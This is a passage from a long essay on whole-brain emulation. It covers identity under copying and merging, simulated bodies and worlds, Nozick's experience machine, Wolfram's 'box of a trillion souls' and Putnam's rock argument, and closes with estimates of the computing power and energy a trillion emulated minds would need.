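Operators could also use a pause to move the person to a different computer. A psychological theorist would consider this a routine transfer, but someone who thinks survival requires physical continuity has reason to be alarmed. On that view, a man might survive years of gradual replacement and then die when an operator copied him to a new server and erased the old one. To be safe, he would have to stay on the same hardware and have engineers replace its parts a few at a time.

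Chalmers thinks it reasonable to say that someone could survive even a complete redesign of their mind, if it happened one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. If so, a man who had committed fraud might gradually remove both his memory of it and the greed that caused it. He would be the same person on this account, though he would have little in common with the one who deserved the punishment. A court might still hold him responsible for the edits, since otherwise anyone could escape blame by deleting the evidence from their own mind.

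Branching complicates promises in a similar way. Suppose A borrows £1,000 and then becomes B and C. If neither of them is A, it might seem that nobody owes the money, and debtors could cancel their debts by copying themselves. If each of them owes the full amount, the lender could profit from the copying. Making B and C jointly liable for £1,000 works well enough for money, but not for a promise to marry someone or to spend every Sunday with an elderly father. Since A could foresee these problems, she might reasonably have a duty to ask the people she had made promises to before copying herself.

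Responsibility for crimes would depend heavily on when the copy was made. If A planned and committed a theft before the copying, B and C both remember it and both have the character that led to it, so it would be hard to justify punishing only one of them. If B steals something after the copying, C is no more to blame than an identical twin would be. The case is harder to judge if a backup was made after A had formed the plan but before she carried it out, because the person restored from it intended the theft but never committed it.

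Merging would reverse the branching problem. Suppose B and C live apart for a year and a technician then combines them into one person, D, who has both sets of memories. D can't be identical to both, because B and C were two people, and the same four answers are available as before. It isn't clear that such a merge is possible. If a synapse has a strength of 0.2 in B and 0.8 in C, the average of 0.5 might preserve neither person's memory. But if the merge worked, and B had spent the year defrauding pensioners while C looked after a sick parent, D would remember doing both. Anyone who punished D for the fraud would also be punishing the person who had looked after the parent.

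## What changes when the body and the world are simulated too

Emulated people would need an environment to live in. A brain model running on its own has nothing to see or act on. It also lacks signals from inside a body, such as the heartbeat, the fullness of the stomach and the need to breathe. Neuroscientists call the sensing of these internal conditions interoception. The body also influences the brain through hormones, which travel in the blood instead of along nerves.

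In their 2008 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between an "adequate" simulated body, which gives the brain model enough of the right information to function and act, and a "convincing" one, which feels nearly or exactly like the original. They make the same distinction for the simulated world, and suspect that a person could live in a merely adequate one but would find it confining.

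### One round of the exchange

Suppose an emulated woman reaches for a mug of tea. Three programs have to work together:

1. The world model calculates where the mug is, how hot it is and what light reaches her eyes.
2. The body model turns this into spikes in the nerves from her eyes, skin and joints. It also updates her pulse, breathing, blood sugar and stomach.
3. The brain model receives the spikes, along with the levels of hormones and nutrients in her blood.
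4. It calculates the brain's next activity, including the signals that go out to her muscles, heart, gut and glands.
5. The body model moves her hand and adjusts her pulse, the world model moves the mug, and the next round begins.

Some parts of this loop have to run much faster than others. The simulation could update hormone levels every few seconds, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that realistic touch may need around a thousand updates a second. If the programs exchanged information only every 15 milliseconds, as in Eon's virtual fly, a hand moving at one metre per second would travel 1.5 centimetres between exchanges. Her fingers could be inside the mug before she felt it. At a thousand exchanges a second, the hand would travel only a millimetre between them.

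It is also unclear where the brain model should stop. Zanichelli and colleagues describe evidence that people's movements are tuned to the size, weight and muscles of their own limbs, through changes in the spinal cord as well as the brain. If a laboratory scanned only a violinist's brain and gave the emulation standard arms, she might remember every piece but play badly until she practised.

### What a coarse body would change

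Hunger depends partly on stomach stretch and on hormones that rise before meals or signal how much fat the body has stored. If the body model held these at a comfortable level, the woman could taste food but might never want it. Sandberg and Bostrom think fairly simple models of nutrients and hormones could restore a realistic response to eating.

Mood is harder to reproduce, because the heart can influence fear as well as respond to it. In 2023 Brian Hsueh, Ritchie Chen and colleagues genetically altered mice so that light could pace their hearts, then used it to raise their heart rate to 900 beats a minute. The mice became more cautious in exposed parts of a maze and less willing to press a lever for water when it sometimes gave a shock. Suppressing activity in the posterior insula, a brain region that processes signals from the body, weakened the effect. The study shows cause and effect,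 but only in mice, and the researchers measured behaviour rather than feelings. It still gives a reason to doubt that an emulation with a fixed pulse would feel fear exactly as the original did.

Studies of spinal injury, which blocks many signals between body and brain, have had mixed results. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was himself paraplegic, published interviews with 25 men with such injuries. They described weaker anger and fear than before, especially if the injury was high on the spine. But they were comparing their present feelings with memories from before a catastrophic injury. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues compared injured people with two other groups, one of them disabled in other ways, and found that the injured people still had strong emotions. Many reported more intense fear than before. Neither study shows what happens to a brain without a body,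 because hormones still reach the brain after a spinal injury, as do signals from the heart and gut along the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord.

Leaving out the world might be risky too. In the 1950s, researchers at McGill University paid male students $20 a day to lie in bed wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Most gave up within a few days, and many had trouble thinking or saw things that weren't there. Expectation may explain some of these effects. In 1964, Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put 20 men in a room without real deprivation and gave half of them a release form and a "panic button", and that half showed more of the symptoms. The men in both experiments could still feel their heartbeats and breathing, so an emulation with no input at all would be far more deprived.

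Leaving pain signals out of the simulated body might not prevent pain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest activating pain receptors only when simulated forces or temperatures are too high, and think pain from inflammation may be unnecessary. But many amputees feel pain in a limb they no longer have, so an emulation whose body model sent no signals from the legs might still feel pain in them.

The sense of owning a body seems more adaptable. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each participant's hand and stroked it with a brush while stroking a visible rubber hand in the same way. Participants often reported that the rubber hand felt like their own, but much less so when the two brushes were out of step. The main experiment had only ten participants and relied on their own reports, though many later studies have found the same effect. A generic body might soon feel like the woman's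 own if sight and touch arrived together, but a delay between them might make it feel like someone else's.

### Whether a mind needs a living body

This evidence fits equally well with the view that the body is part of the mind and the view that the body matters only because it affects the brain. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) reject the second view in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, arguing that consciousness is an activity of the whole organism as it regulates itself and deals with its surroundings.

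To keep a brain working normally in a vat, engineers would have to adjust the blood supply to each region as the brain's activity changed. The brain and the equipment would have to regulate each other. The equipment would also have to change what the brain saw to match each attempted eye movement. Engineers who got all this working would have built a substitute body.

Block would answer that all this equipment only causes the right brain activity, and that the same experience would occur if the same activity came about in some other way, even by chance in a brain floating alone. Jesse Prinz adds that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity varies with what a person experiences, and that people can feel limbs they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that such findings come from people who are already awake and aware. These findings may explain why someone sees red rather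 than green, but not why she is conscious at all. The brain regions that seem to matter most for consciousness are also closely tied to keeping the body alive.

They compare a disembodied brain to a disembodied stomach, which they say doesn't digest even if it goes through the same internal states. But in the eighteenth century Lazzaro Spallanzani showed that stomach juices dissolve meat in a tube. Whether that counts as digestion depends on whether the word means breaking down food or nourishing an animal, and the dispute about experience has much the same form. Showing that a brain normally needs a body to reach a certain state doesn't establish that the body is part of the experience.

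The obvious reply to Thompson and Cosmelli is to emulate the body as well as the brain. Their definition leaves some room for this, because a substitute body need not be made of flesh, but it must sustain itself and control its interactions with the outside world. However, they want its senses and limbs to be synthetic rather than virtual, partly because they think no computer could calculate the right stimulation or store every possibility in advance. Storing every possibility would be hopeless, since ten successive choices with ten options each lead to ten billion possible histories. But a world model only has to calculate the consequences of the ten choices the woman makes, much as a video game does. The earlier objection that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive still applies, however detailed the body is.

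Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a body with about 600 realistic muscles would take about 100 trillion calculations a second. A world convincing to every sense would take several hundred trillion more. The simulated world could be imperfect, since people don't notice a 20 per cent change in an object's length unless they are paying attention to it. Sandberg and Bostrom call the computation needed for the world minuscule compared with that for the brain, but this depends on how much detail the brain needs. Their estimates for the brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ calculations a second, and at the low end the body and world would add roughly half as much again.

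The simulation would need far more computation if the body had to be modeled in as much detail as the brain, because the body has some 30 trillion cells, about 350 times the number of neurons in the brain. Few people think personal identity requires that much detail. As Zanichelli and colleagues point out, people lose limbs, receive new organs and hear through implants without becoming someone else. A person's usual temperament may depend more on body chemistry, so a laboratory that wanted to preserve it should probably measure the person's hormones before the scan.

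### The experience machine

Even a convincing simulated body and world might seem like a pleasant deception. Robert Nozick made the best-known argument for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences beforehand, but while you have them you don't realise that a machine is producing them. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

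Perhaps people refuse because they prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students whether they would want to leave if they learned that their lives so far had been a simulation. The table gives his results, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported them, beside those of two later papers. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested Nozick's case and a new one about a stranger called Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way.

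| Choice | Researcher | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or stay in reality | Weijers | 84% (66 of 79) |
| Leave the machine for an unknown real life | De Brigard | 54% |
| Leave it for life in a maximum-security prison | De Brigard | 13% (3 of 24) |
| Leave it for life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| For Boris: a much more enjoyable machine life or a real one | Weijers | About 45% |
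| For Boris: two equally happy lives | Rowland | 90% (73 of 81) |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives only the 13 per cent as De Brigard's result, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. That figure comes from the prison version, where reality is plainly worse, and with 24 students the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 32 per cent. The version with an unknown real life is a fairer comparison. About 84 per cent should have left the machine if people cared only about reality, and about 16 per cent if they cared only about keeping what they had. In that version 54 per cent chose to leave, which suggests that both matter, though the two researchers questioned different groups of students.

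Weijers also reports Basil Smith's criticism that De Brigard's cases treat relationships differently from Nozick's. Students who imagined leaving the machine also had to imagine leaving everyone they had ever known. Their apparent preference for the familiar may therefore be partly loyalty to those people.

Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, since he removed the difference in happiness between the two lives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his survey severely flawed because it didn't let participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But when he asked participants to explain their choices, only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference, so the missing option is a smaller problem than the encyclopedia suggests. Still, the surveys measure preferences, and people can prefer something that doesn't make their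 lives better.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to the virtual world Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. The example is useful, but these users also have bodies and lives outside it, which an emulated person might not.

### Virtual objects and real people

In Nozick's tank, events follow a plan, the user is deceived, and the friend she makes does not exist. An emulated woman, by contrast, could know where she was, and her world could respond to whatever she chose to do. If she wrote a novel there, she would really have written it, because the words would have come from her rather than from a machine that made her feel like a novelist.

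In his book *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that the objects around her would be real as well. On his view, a virtual chair is a data structure in a computer that exists and has effects, such as stopping her virtual body from falling. It is not a wooden chair, and a virtual kitten is not a kitten, but two people who talk in a virtual room have really talked. Chalmers concludes that life in a virtual world can be as meaningful as life outside one, though, like physical life, it need not be good.

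The philosophers Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman think virtual objects are fictions. On their account, users treat images as props in a game of make-believe, like children who pretend that a tree stump is a bear. This account naturally fits a visitor who can take off a headset. It is less convincing for someone whose body is part of the same program, because she cannot leave the game, and she falls if the data for her chair vanish. Still, virtual objects could have effects without having the same value as physical ones. Someone who loved walking in an ancient forest because of its age and the living things in it might reasonably feel that a perfect virtual forest lacked both.

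The other people in a simulated world matter more than its objects. Suppose the woman's closest friend in this world is another conscious emulation. He can be hurt, change his mind and miss her when she is away, so the friendship has everything that matters in an ordinary one. Suppose instead that he is a script that produces affectionate sentences and feels nothing. Her days might feel exactly the same, but she would be wrong to think that he cared about her. If the script were good enough, she could not reliably discover this by talking to him. The operators could tell her whether his program emulated a brain, but learning that it did would reassure her only if emulations are conscious.

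Real companions also limit which experiences a simulated world can guarantee. Nozick's experience machine could let every user win the same chess championship, but users who share a world can't all win it. A friend with a mind of his own may also refuse an invitation to dinner.

### What a person would keep

Whoever controlled the body model would have unusual power over the person. An operator could make her calmer by changing a simulated hormone, without editing her memories. Many features of human life would therefore become settings someone could alter. The table assumes the brain model is accurate.

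| Feature | Outcome | Assumption behind it | When it would be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Kept | The scan captures whatever stores memories | The scan misses it, or someone deletes it |
| Character | Mostly kept, but changeable | Brain structure fixes most of it, and the body model supplies her usual body chemistry | Someone alters either model too far |
| Bodily feeling | Changeable | Emulations are conscious, and a simulated body is enough | Experience requires a living organism |
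| Relationships | Kept, in altered form | Other real minds can reach her and accept her | Only scripted characters keep her company |
| Ageing | Changeable | The models include bodily decline only if someone adds it | The operators leave it out |
| Mortality | Changeable | Restoring a backup counts as survival | Never entirely, because every copy could be destroyed |
| Dependence on others | Kept, in altered form | Other people supply the power, repairs and world | Machines maintain themselves and she controls them |

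## The box of a trillion souls and the rock beside it

If one person could live in a simulated body and world, perhaps a whole civilisation could. Wolfram's fullest account of such a future comes at the end of his 2016 conversation *AI & The Future Of Civilization*. He supposes that people can readily upload human consciousness, and that before long a trillion virtualised souls share one box. He hopes the box will use molecular computing, perhaps derived from biology. Anyone looking inside would find molecules and electrons doing elaborate things, but the electrons in a rock beside the box do elaborate things too. Wolfram says the difference is that the details of the box's activity came from the history of civilisation, including people watching videos made in 2015, while the rock has only its geological history.

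Wolfram had made the same comparison, without the box, in his 2010 talk at Harvard. He described a "lump of material" whose atoms and electrons encode our entire existence. He said that no abstract computational test could distinguish it from an ordinary lump, and that only a "thread of history" ties it to us. He thought the same would be true of a lump containing an advanced alien civilisation. By June 2015 the box was the subject of a radio segment, The World's *The Box of a Trillion Souls*.

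In *A New Kind of Science*, a 2017 essay about his book of the same name, Wolfram adds that someone who didn't know what to look for could not tell that the box was special. The souls might also tire of simulating our universe and explore others with different laws. In the version Scientific American published, the computations in the box differ from the rock's because they are "in a sense our computations", connected to human characteristics and purposes.

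The argument behind all these versions runs roughly as follows:

1. People will be able to reproduce everything a brain does in digital form, so a box could hold a trillion minds.
2. Physically, the box is a collection of particles moving in elaborate ways.
3. So is the rock.
4. By the Principle of Computational Equivalence, neither performs a more sophisticated computation than the other.
5. So there is no abstract difference between them, and what distinguishes the box is its history.

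### Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite illustration of the principle is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the automaton he calls rule 30, a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the whole rule is:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
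|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second line, read as a binary number, is 30. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The left edge of the rule 30 pattern stays regular, but the middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, soon looks random. By 2010, Wolfram's software Mathematica had been using rule 30 to generate random numbers for 23 years.

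Suppose we want the colour of the middle cell in row one million. The direct method is to work through the rows in order, updating about half a trillion cells. Some other automata allow a shortcut. In rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. Starting from one black cell, this rule produces the pattern of odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, so a program can find any cell in row one million by comparing two binary numbers of about 20 digits. Wolfram calls a process "computationally irreducible" if it has no such shortcut.

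He derives irreducibility from the principle of equivalence. To predict what rule 30 will do without following every step, a brain or computer would need to be more sophisticated than rule 30, and the principle implies that neither is. Irreducibility is also why he gives history so much weight. If a civilisation could calculate its final state directly, living through the centuries in between would add nothing to the calculation.

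### What mathematicians have proved

A system is universal if, given the right starting state, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. According to the principle, even very simple rules will often be universal, and there are proofs for some cases. Matthew Cook published a proof for another cellular automaton, rule 110, in 2004. In 2007 Alex Smith won Wolfram's prize for proving that the Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal.

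The evidence is weaker for rule 30. The Scientific American article lists it as universal, but Wolfram conceded in 2017 that rule 30 might perform a fundamentally simpler computation than a hurricane or a brain, and that the principle "might not be true". In 2019 he offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about its middle column. One was whether finding the *n*th cell always takes work at least proportional to *n*, so irreducibility was still a conjecture even for his favourite example.

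Wolfram describes the principle as partly like a theorem, partly like a law of nature and partly like a definition. This makes it hard to test, because evidence that could count against a law of nature could not refute a definition of "sophisticated".

Some systems are neither simple nor universal, and their behaviour can still be undecidable. Albert Muchnik in 1956 and Richard Friedberg in 1957 independently proved that some problems are too hard for any program but still easier than the halting problem, the problem of telling whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. In 2003 Klaus Sutner constructed cellular automata of this intermediate difficulty. Wolfram's principle covers only "almost all" processes, so a few exceptions would not refute it, and the known ones are artificial.

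The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more damaging criticism in *Complexity: A Guided Tour* (2009). She is willing to believe that her brain and a roundworm's are both approximately universal, within the limits of their memory, but not that the computations they actually perform are equally sophisticated.

Her criticism exposes a gap between the fourth and fifth steps of the argument. Two identical laptops have the same computing power, but one can be playing chess while the other calculates wages. Universality concerns what a system *could* compute from a suitable starting state. Rule 110 can add numbers only if someone encodes the numbers in its first row, and nobody has prepared the rock to run a mind. Even if the rock's electrons have as much computing power as the box, the two may differ abstractly in *which* computation they perform.

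### How to find any program in a rock

Putnam argued that this difference disappears too. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he claimed to prove that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states.

Take an automaton that simply alternates between states A and B, and watch a rock for four minutes. The rock is always exchanging heat and other influences with its surroundings, so Putnam assumed that it never returns to exactly the same physical state. Let s1 stand for everything the rock goes through in the first minute, s2 for the second, and so on. We can then label these states however we like:

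| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| First labelling | A | B | A | B |
| Second labelling | A | B | C | C |

In the first labelling, A means "s1 or s3" and B means "s2 or s4". Whenever the rock is in A, it then moves to B, and whenever it is in B with time remaining, it moves back to A. The laws of physics cause each change, so the rock seems to implement the automaton. In the second labelling, the same rock implements a countdown that stops at C over the same four minutes.

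The method works for a run of any length. An emulation that advances in microsecond steps goes through 3.6 billion states in an hour. If we divide an hour of the rock's existence into 3.6 billion intervals and label them in order with those states, the rock has apparently run the emulated woman's brain.

Putnam had helped found functionalism and was now attacking it. If everything implements every computation, implementing a particular one cannot be what gives something a mind. John Searle, who devised the Chinese room, similarly claimed that the wall behind him contained some pattern of molecular movement with the same structure as WordStar, a word processor.

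### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do. If someone had kicked the rock during the second minute, it would have entered a state with no label, and Putnam's scheme doesn't determine what should follow. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances.

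Chalmers then found that this requirement alone is too weak. Suppose the rock contains a reliable clock, such as a radioactive sample, and a "dial", some feature that stays wherever it is set. The dial can represent an automaton's starting state and the clock the number of steps since then. For any automaton that takes no input, we can label the combinations of dial and clock so that every transition matches the automaton's, including those that would have followed from a different starting state. A rock with a clock and a dial would therefore still implement the woman's brain, as long as the brain received no input.

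He therefore required an implementation to respond correctly to inputs and to have matching parts. In the earlier two-cell device, *x* takes the old value of *y* at each step, and *y* takes the old value of *x*, flipped if someone is pressing a button. To implement this device, a rock would need one region for *x*, a separate region for *y*, and some outside influence that corresponds to the button. The two regions would have to change correctly in eight cases, since each of the four combinations of values can occur with or without a press.

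A rock might pass a test with eight cases by luck. But a machine with 100 on–off parts has about 10³⁰ combinations of states before counting inputs, and a brain has billions of neurons. Nobody would expect a rock to satisfy that many conditions by accident. An emulation can satisfy them because its program makes each simulated neuron depend on the right others.

This defence depends on events that never happen, which raises the question of how they could affect what anyone feels. The computer scientist Mark Bishop raised this objection in *Dancing with Pixies* (2002), with an argument much like Chalmers's own about replacing neurons. Suppose a robot is conscious during some run of its program. Engineers delete the instructions that the run never uses, one at a time, until the machine can only step through one fixed sequence. The actual run is the same at every stage. If the robot's experience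 fades, it fades even though nothing that happens has changed. If the experience remains, a fixed sequence is enough to produce it, and Putnam's rock also goes through a fixed sequence.

Chalmers answers that each deletion changes the machine's causal organisation, so he never claimed that experience would stay the same. This is consistent, but it has the uncomfortable consequence that cutting a wire that carries no signal might alter an experience. A functionalist can make this easier to accept by adding that one unused wire is a tiny part of the organisation and that losing it would make little difference, but the consequence remains.

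### Who does the computing?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises another objection to Putnam's argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Someone might claim that a waterfall plays chess because a suitable code would translate positions into movements of water, and the water's later movements into good moves. Aaronson suggests asking whether access to the waterfall makes those moves any easier to find. If a program that consults the waterfall has to do as much work as one that ignores it, the translation computes the moves and the waterfall contributes nothing.

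The same is true of the rock. We had to know what the automaton would do before we could write the labels ABAB. Someone would have to run the woman's emulation and record 3.6 billion states before they could label an hour of the rock as an hour of her life. The rock would then be unnecessary, because they could attach the same labels to the numbers from 1 to 3.6 billion.

A translation can supply the information we appear to find in noise. Suppose the rock produces the noise 0110 and we want the message 1011. We can get it with the key 1101 by flipping each digit of the noise where the key has a 1. Every other four-digit message has its own key. Each key is as long as its message, and we can find it only if we already know the message.

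*Observer Theory* (Wolfram 2023) makes the related point that observers treat many different states of a system as equivalent. Some computation has to carry out this grouping. Putnam's labels group s1 with s3 only to get the desired result, and nothing in the rock does the grouping.

Even Wolfram's own evidence has led to a dispute about where the computing happens. In Smith's proof about the two-state machine, the machine starts on an infinite tape with a pattern that never repeats. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt objected that if such a tape is allowed, some machines known not to be universal would count as universal. Smith's defenders replied that the process that writes the pattern is too simple to be universal itself, so it could not be doing the computing for the machine.

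Aaronson's test allows for minds that are hard to recognise. He has also discussed a brain emulation that runs under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process scrambled data without unscrambling them. Anyone without the key would see what looked like noise, and the key might be in another galaxy. But the key would be short, and using it would not require running the brain again. Each part of the program would have a scrambled counterpart, and these counterparts would affect one another in the right way. A box encrypted like this might be as unreadable as the rock, but its computation would still differ from the rock's. So even if outsiders can't tell that a box is special, it doesn't follow that only its history makes it special.

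### Would a box that formed by chance contain minds?

We can separate history from causal structure by imagining objects that have only one of them. Suppose someone melts the box, and an exact duplicate of the working box forms by accident somewhere else.

| Object | Produced by human history | Has the causal structure of a trillion minds |
|---|---|---|
| The working box | Yes | Yes |
| The melted box | Yes | No |
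| The accidental box | No | Yes |
| The rock | No | No |

The melted box had the same history as the working box until it was melted, but no one would think it still contains souls. This does not refute Wolfram's claim, because he says that the *details* of what happens in the box came from civilisation, and melting destroys those details. But this means that history matters partly because of the structure it produced, and the accidental box has that structure without the history.

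Such an accident is extremely unlikely but possible in principle, and the two answers differ on what it would produce. If causal structure is what matters, the accidental box contains a trillion minds as soon as it starts running. If one of them complains of a headache, the same processes produce the complaint as in the working box, and it is hard to see how lacking a past could make the headache painless.

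It is much more plausible that history determines what thoughts are about. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling an exact replica of him. He thought this "Swampman" could not mean anything by the word "house", because it had never learned the word by encountering houses or people who talked about them. A woman in the accidental box might ask for her husband although no husband had ever existed. She would not be the continuation of any earlier person, and most of her apparent memories would be false.

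Purpose also depends on history. In his 2010 talk, Wolfram asked whether a chipped flint was a Stone Age tool or a stone with random chips in it. Two flints could have exactly the same shape even if someone made only one of them to cut meat. He concludes that there is no abstract test for purpose, and much of what he says about the box is about purpose. He calls the lump that encodes us special "at least to us". That explains well why we would value the box more than the rock, but it leaves open whether either contains experiences.

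### Rick Searle's objection

The writer Rick Searle (not John Searle) criticised the scenario in Utopia or Dystopia's *A Box of a Trillion Souls*, two weeks after the 2016 conversation appeared. He argues that Wolfram generalises computational equivalence too far and so undermines his own better idea, the importance of particular pasts. Searle thinks most natural systems are not general-purpose computers. He compares them to a machine that the engineer Danny Hillis built as a young man, which could play only noughts and crosses. Human thinking is far more flexible, but evolution, culture and personal experience have still given it a definite shape.

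A general-purpose computer can imitate a special-purpose one, so this doesn't show that emulation is impossible. Wolfram makes particular pasts the whole difference between the box and the rock, but he treats the past mainly as a fact about where the computations came from. For Searle, a person's past is present in their physical structure, which may be more fundamental than any computation we use to describe it. Searle's account better explains why history matters. A woman's childhood affects what she does today because it changed her brain, and an emulation that failed to copy those changes would not behave like her, whatever its origins.

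Searle also argues that simulation faces a dilemma. If it compresses the world, it loses the particular details that make things real. If it compresses nothing, it is hard to see how a person, let alone a trillion, could fit in a box. The first half of the dilemma holds only if every detail matters, but an emulation needs to keep only the details that affect how a person thinks and acts.

### Wolfram's later test for consciousness

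Five years after the Edge conversation, Wolfram (2021) proposed a difference that does not depend on history. In *What Is Consciousness?*, he writes that he had long assumed consciousness was just another product of sophisticated computation, and therefore common in nature. He now calls it a "step down" from computation in general. Billions of neurons work in parallel, but the brain combines their activity into something like a single sequence of definite thoughts. When this integration fails, neurons may still fire, but nothing we would normally call consciousness seems to remain.

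In his view, the weather is as computationally sophisticated as a brain, but its activity is spread out and nothing seems to combine it into a coherent thread of experience. He does not return to the rock, but the same reasoning would apply to its electrons. The emulated brains in the accidental box would pass this test, because each would combine its activity as the original brain did. The box as a whole might fail, since its trillion separate threads need not form a single thread.

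Wolfram presents these ideas as preliminary, and the test is hard to apply from outside. He imagines a brain the size of a planet. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter, so the parts of such a brain could not agree on a single state every few milliseconds. The brain might still assume, from the inside, that it had one continuous experience. He also allows for alien kinds of consciousness that are not sequential. Integrated information theory likewise ties experience to structure, though its supporters use a different measure and doubt that ordinary computers have enough of the right kind of structure.

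Wolfram still invokes his earlier principle of computational equivalence in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) when he discusses what larger brains could do. His later position is therefore that minds and other things have equal computational power but differ in structure, which is much closer to what a functionalist would say about the rock.

### Minds with no hardware at all

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) instead accepts that minds might be everywhere. Its central character, Paul Durham, experiments on a digital copy of himself. The copy counts aloud while a computer calculates its successive states, first with longer and longer gaps between them, then in different places and out of order. The copy notices nothing, because each state contains the same memories whenever and wherever the computer produces it.

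Durham concludes that the states don't need a computer to put them in order. If a mind can assemble itself from scattered pieces, it could find those pieces in random events across the universe, which he calls dust. He hires an architect to design a city for digital people, runs it briefly, and lets the machine stop, confident that the city's inhabitants will continue in the dust.

Chalmers's conditions block this step because one scattered speck does not cause the next, and changing the first would leave the second unchanged. Durham's experiment is also less radical than it seems. If a brain is computationally irreducible, nobody can calculate its thousandth state without first doing work equivalent to calculating the previous 999. A computer could display the stored results in any order, but only after going through the process of thinking.

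Egan himself does not take the theory very seriously, though he has said he knows of no purely logical refutation. His main objection is that our world is too orderly. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, far more observers would see chaos than would see simple, uniform laws.

Wolfram has since reached a position somewhat like Durham's. In *What Ultimately Is There?* (2026), he describes the "ruliad", an abstract object that contains every possible computation. He argues that it exists necessarily, just as 1 + 1 = 2 is necessarily true, and that it cannot run on a computer because nothing exists outside it. In his view, "alien minds" are spread throughout the ruliad, and communicating with them would take an immense amount of computation to translate between their rules and ours.

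Unlike the dust, the ruliad links its states by rules, so its minds need not come from arbitrary labels. Wolfram also has an answer to Egan's worry about order. He claims that any observer with limited computing power that believes it persists through time must perceive regular laws, including general relativity and quantum mechanics. If this is right, observers like us could not find themselves in chaos. But his claim rests on a programme in fundamental physics that he announced in 2020, which several physicists criticised at the time for making no testable predictions.

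The ruliad makes it harder to say what building the box would achieve. If every possible computation already exists, so do the computations of all trillion souls, and switching on the machine would only connect some of them to us. Someone who thinks a mind needs actual causes can accept the ruliad as a catalogue of possible minds and still insist that the souls would not exist until somebody built the box.

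## How much computing, memory and energy a trillion minds would need

A box running a trillion minds would need processors, memory, power and cooling. The amount of each depends on how much computing one mind takes, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of at least a quadrillion (10¹⁵).

### Computing for one mind

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. He found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

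Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. An emulation also has to reproduce how a particular brain does them, so it probably needs more. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses his figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a benchmark to estimate how many minds computers could support. This assumes that enough computing for human-level performance is also enough for a mind.

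Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute gives a separate estimate of the computing power needed for each level of detail. To model the electrical behaviour of every branch of every neuron, they divide the brain into 10¹⁵ compartments. Updating each one takes 1,000 operations and happens 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10²² operations a second. Their table gives only 10¹⁸ for simple spiking neurons, although the inputs listed beside that figure multiply to 10¹⁹. Adding the concentrations of chemicals inside cells raises the total to 10²⁵. Most of their workshop participants favoured a level of detail in this range, far above 10¹⁵.

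More recent figures for simple models are closer to Carlsmith's. According to Asimov Press, a simple model neuron takes 1 to 10 million operations a second, or about 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ for all 86 billion neurons. Large human neurons with many thousands of synapses could need more. Zanichelli and colleagues also considered neurons with five compartments each and synapses that change briefly with use. They concluded that a human brain modeled this way would need a computer close in power to xAI's Colossus cluster, which could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Even that model leaves out neuromodulators and could not form lasting memories.

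### Power for a trillion

The power required is the number of minds, times the operations each needs per second, divided by the operations a computer can perform per joule of energy. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a preprint about how much computing a civilisation could power, suggests 10¹² operations per joule for current hardware. Nvidia's B200 chip can reach about four times that at its peak, but real workloads lose energy to cooling, networking and idle time. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations, the calculation is

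10¹² × 10¹⁵ ÷ 10¹² = 10¹⁵ watts

or a kilowatt per mind. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts in all, so the box would need fifty times as much. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. The last row is for a trillion living brains at 20 watts each.

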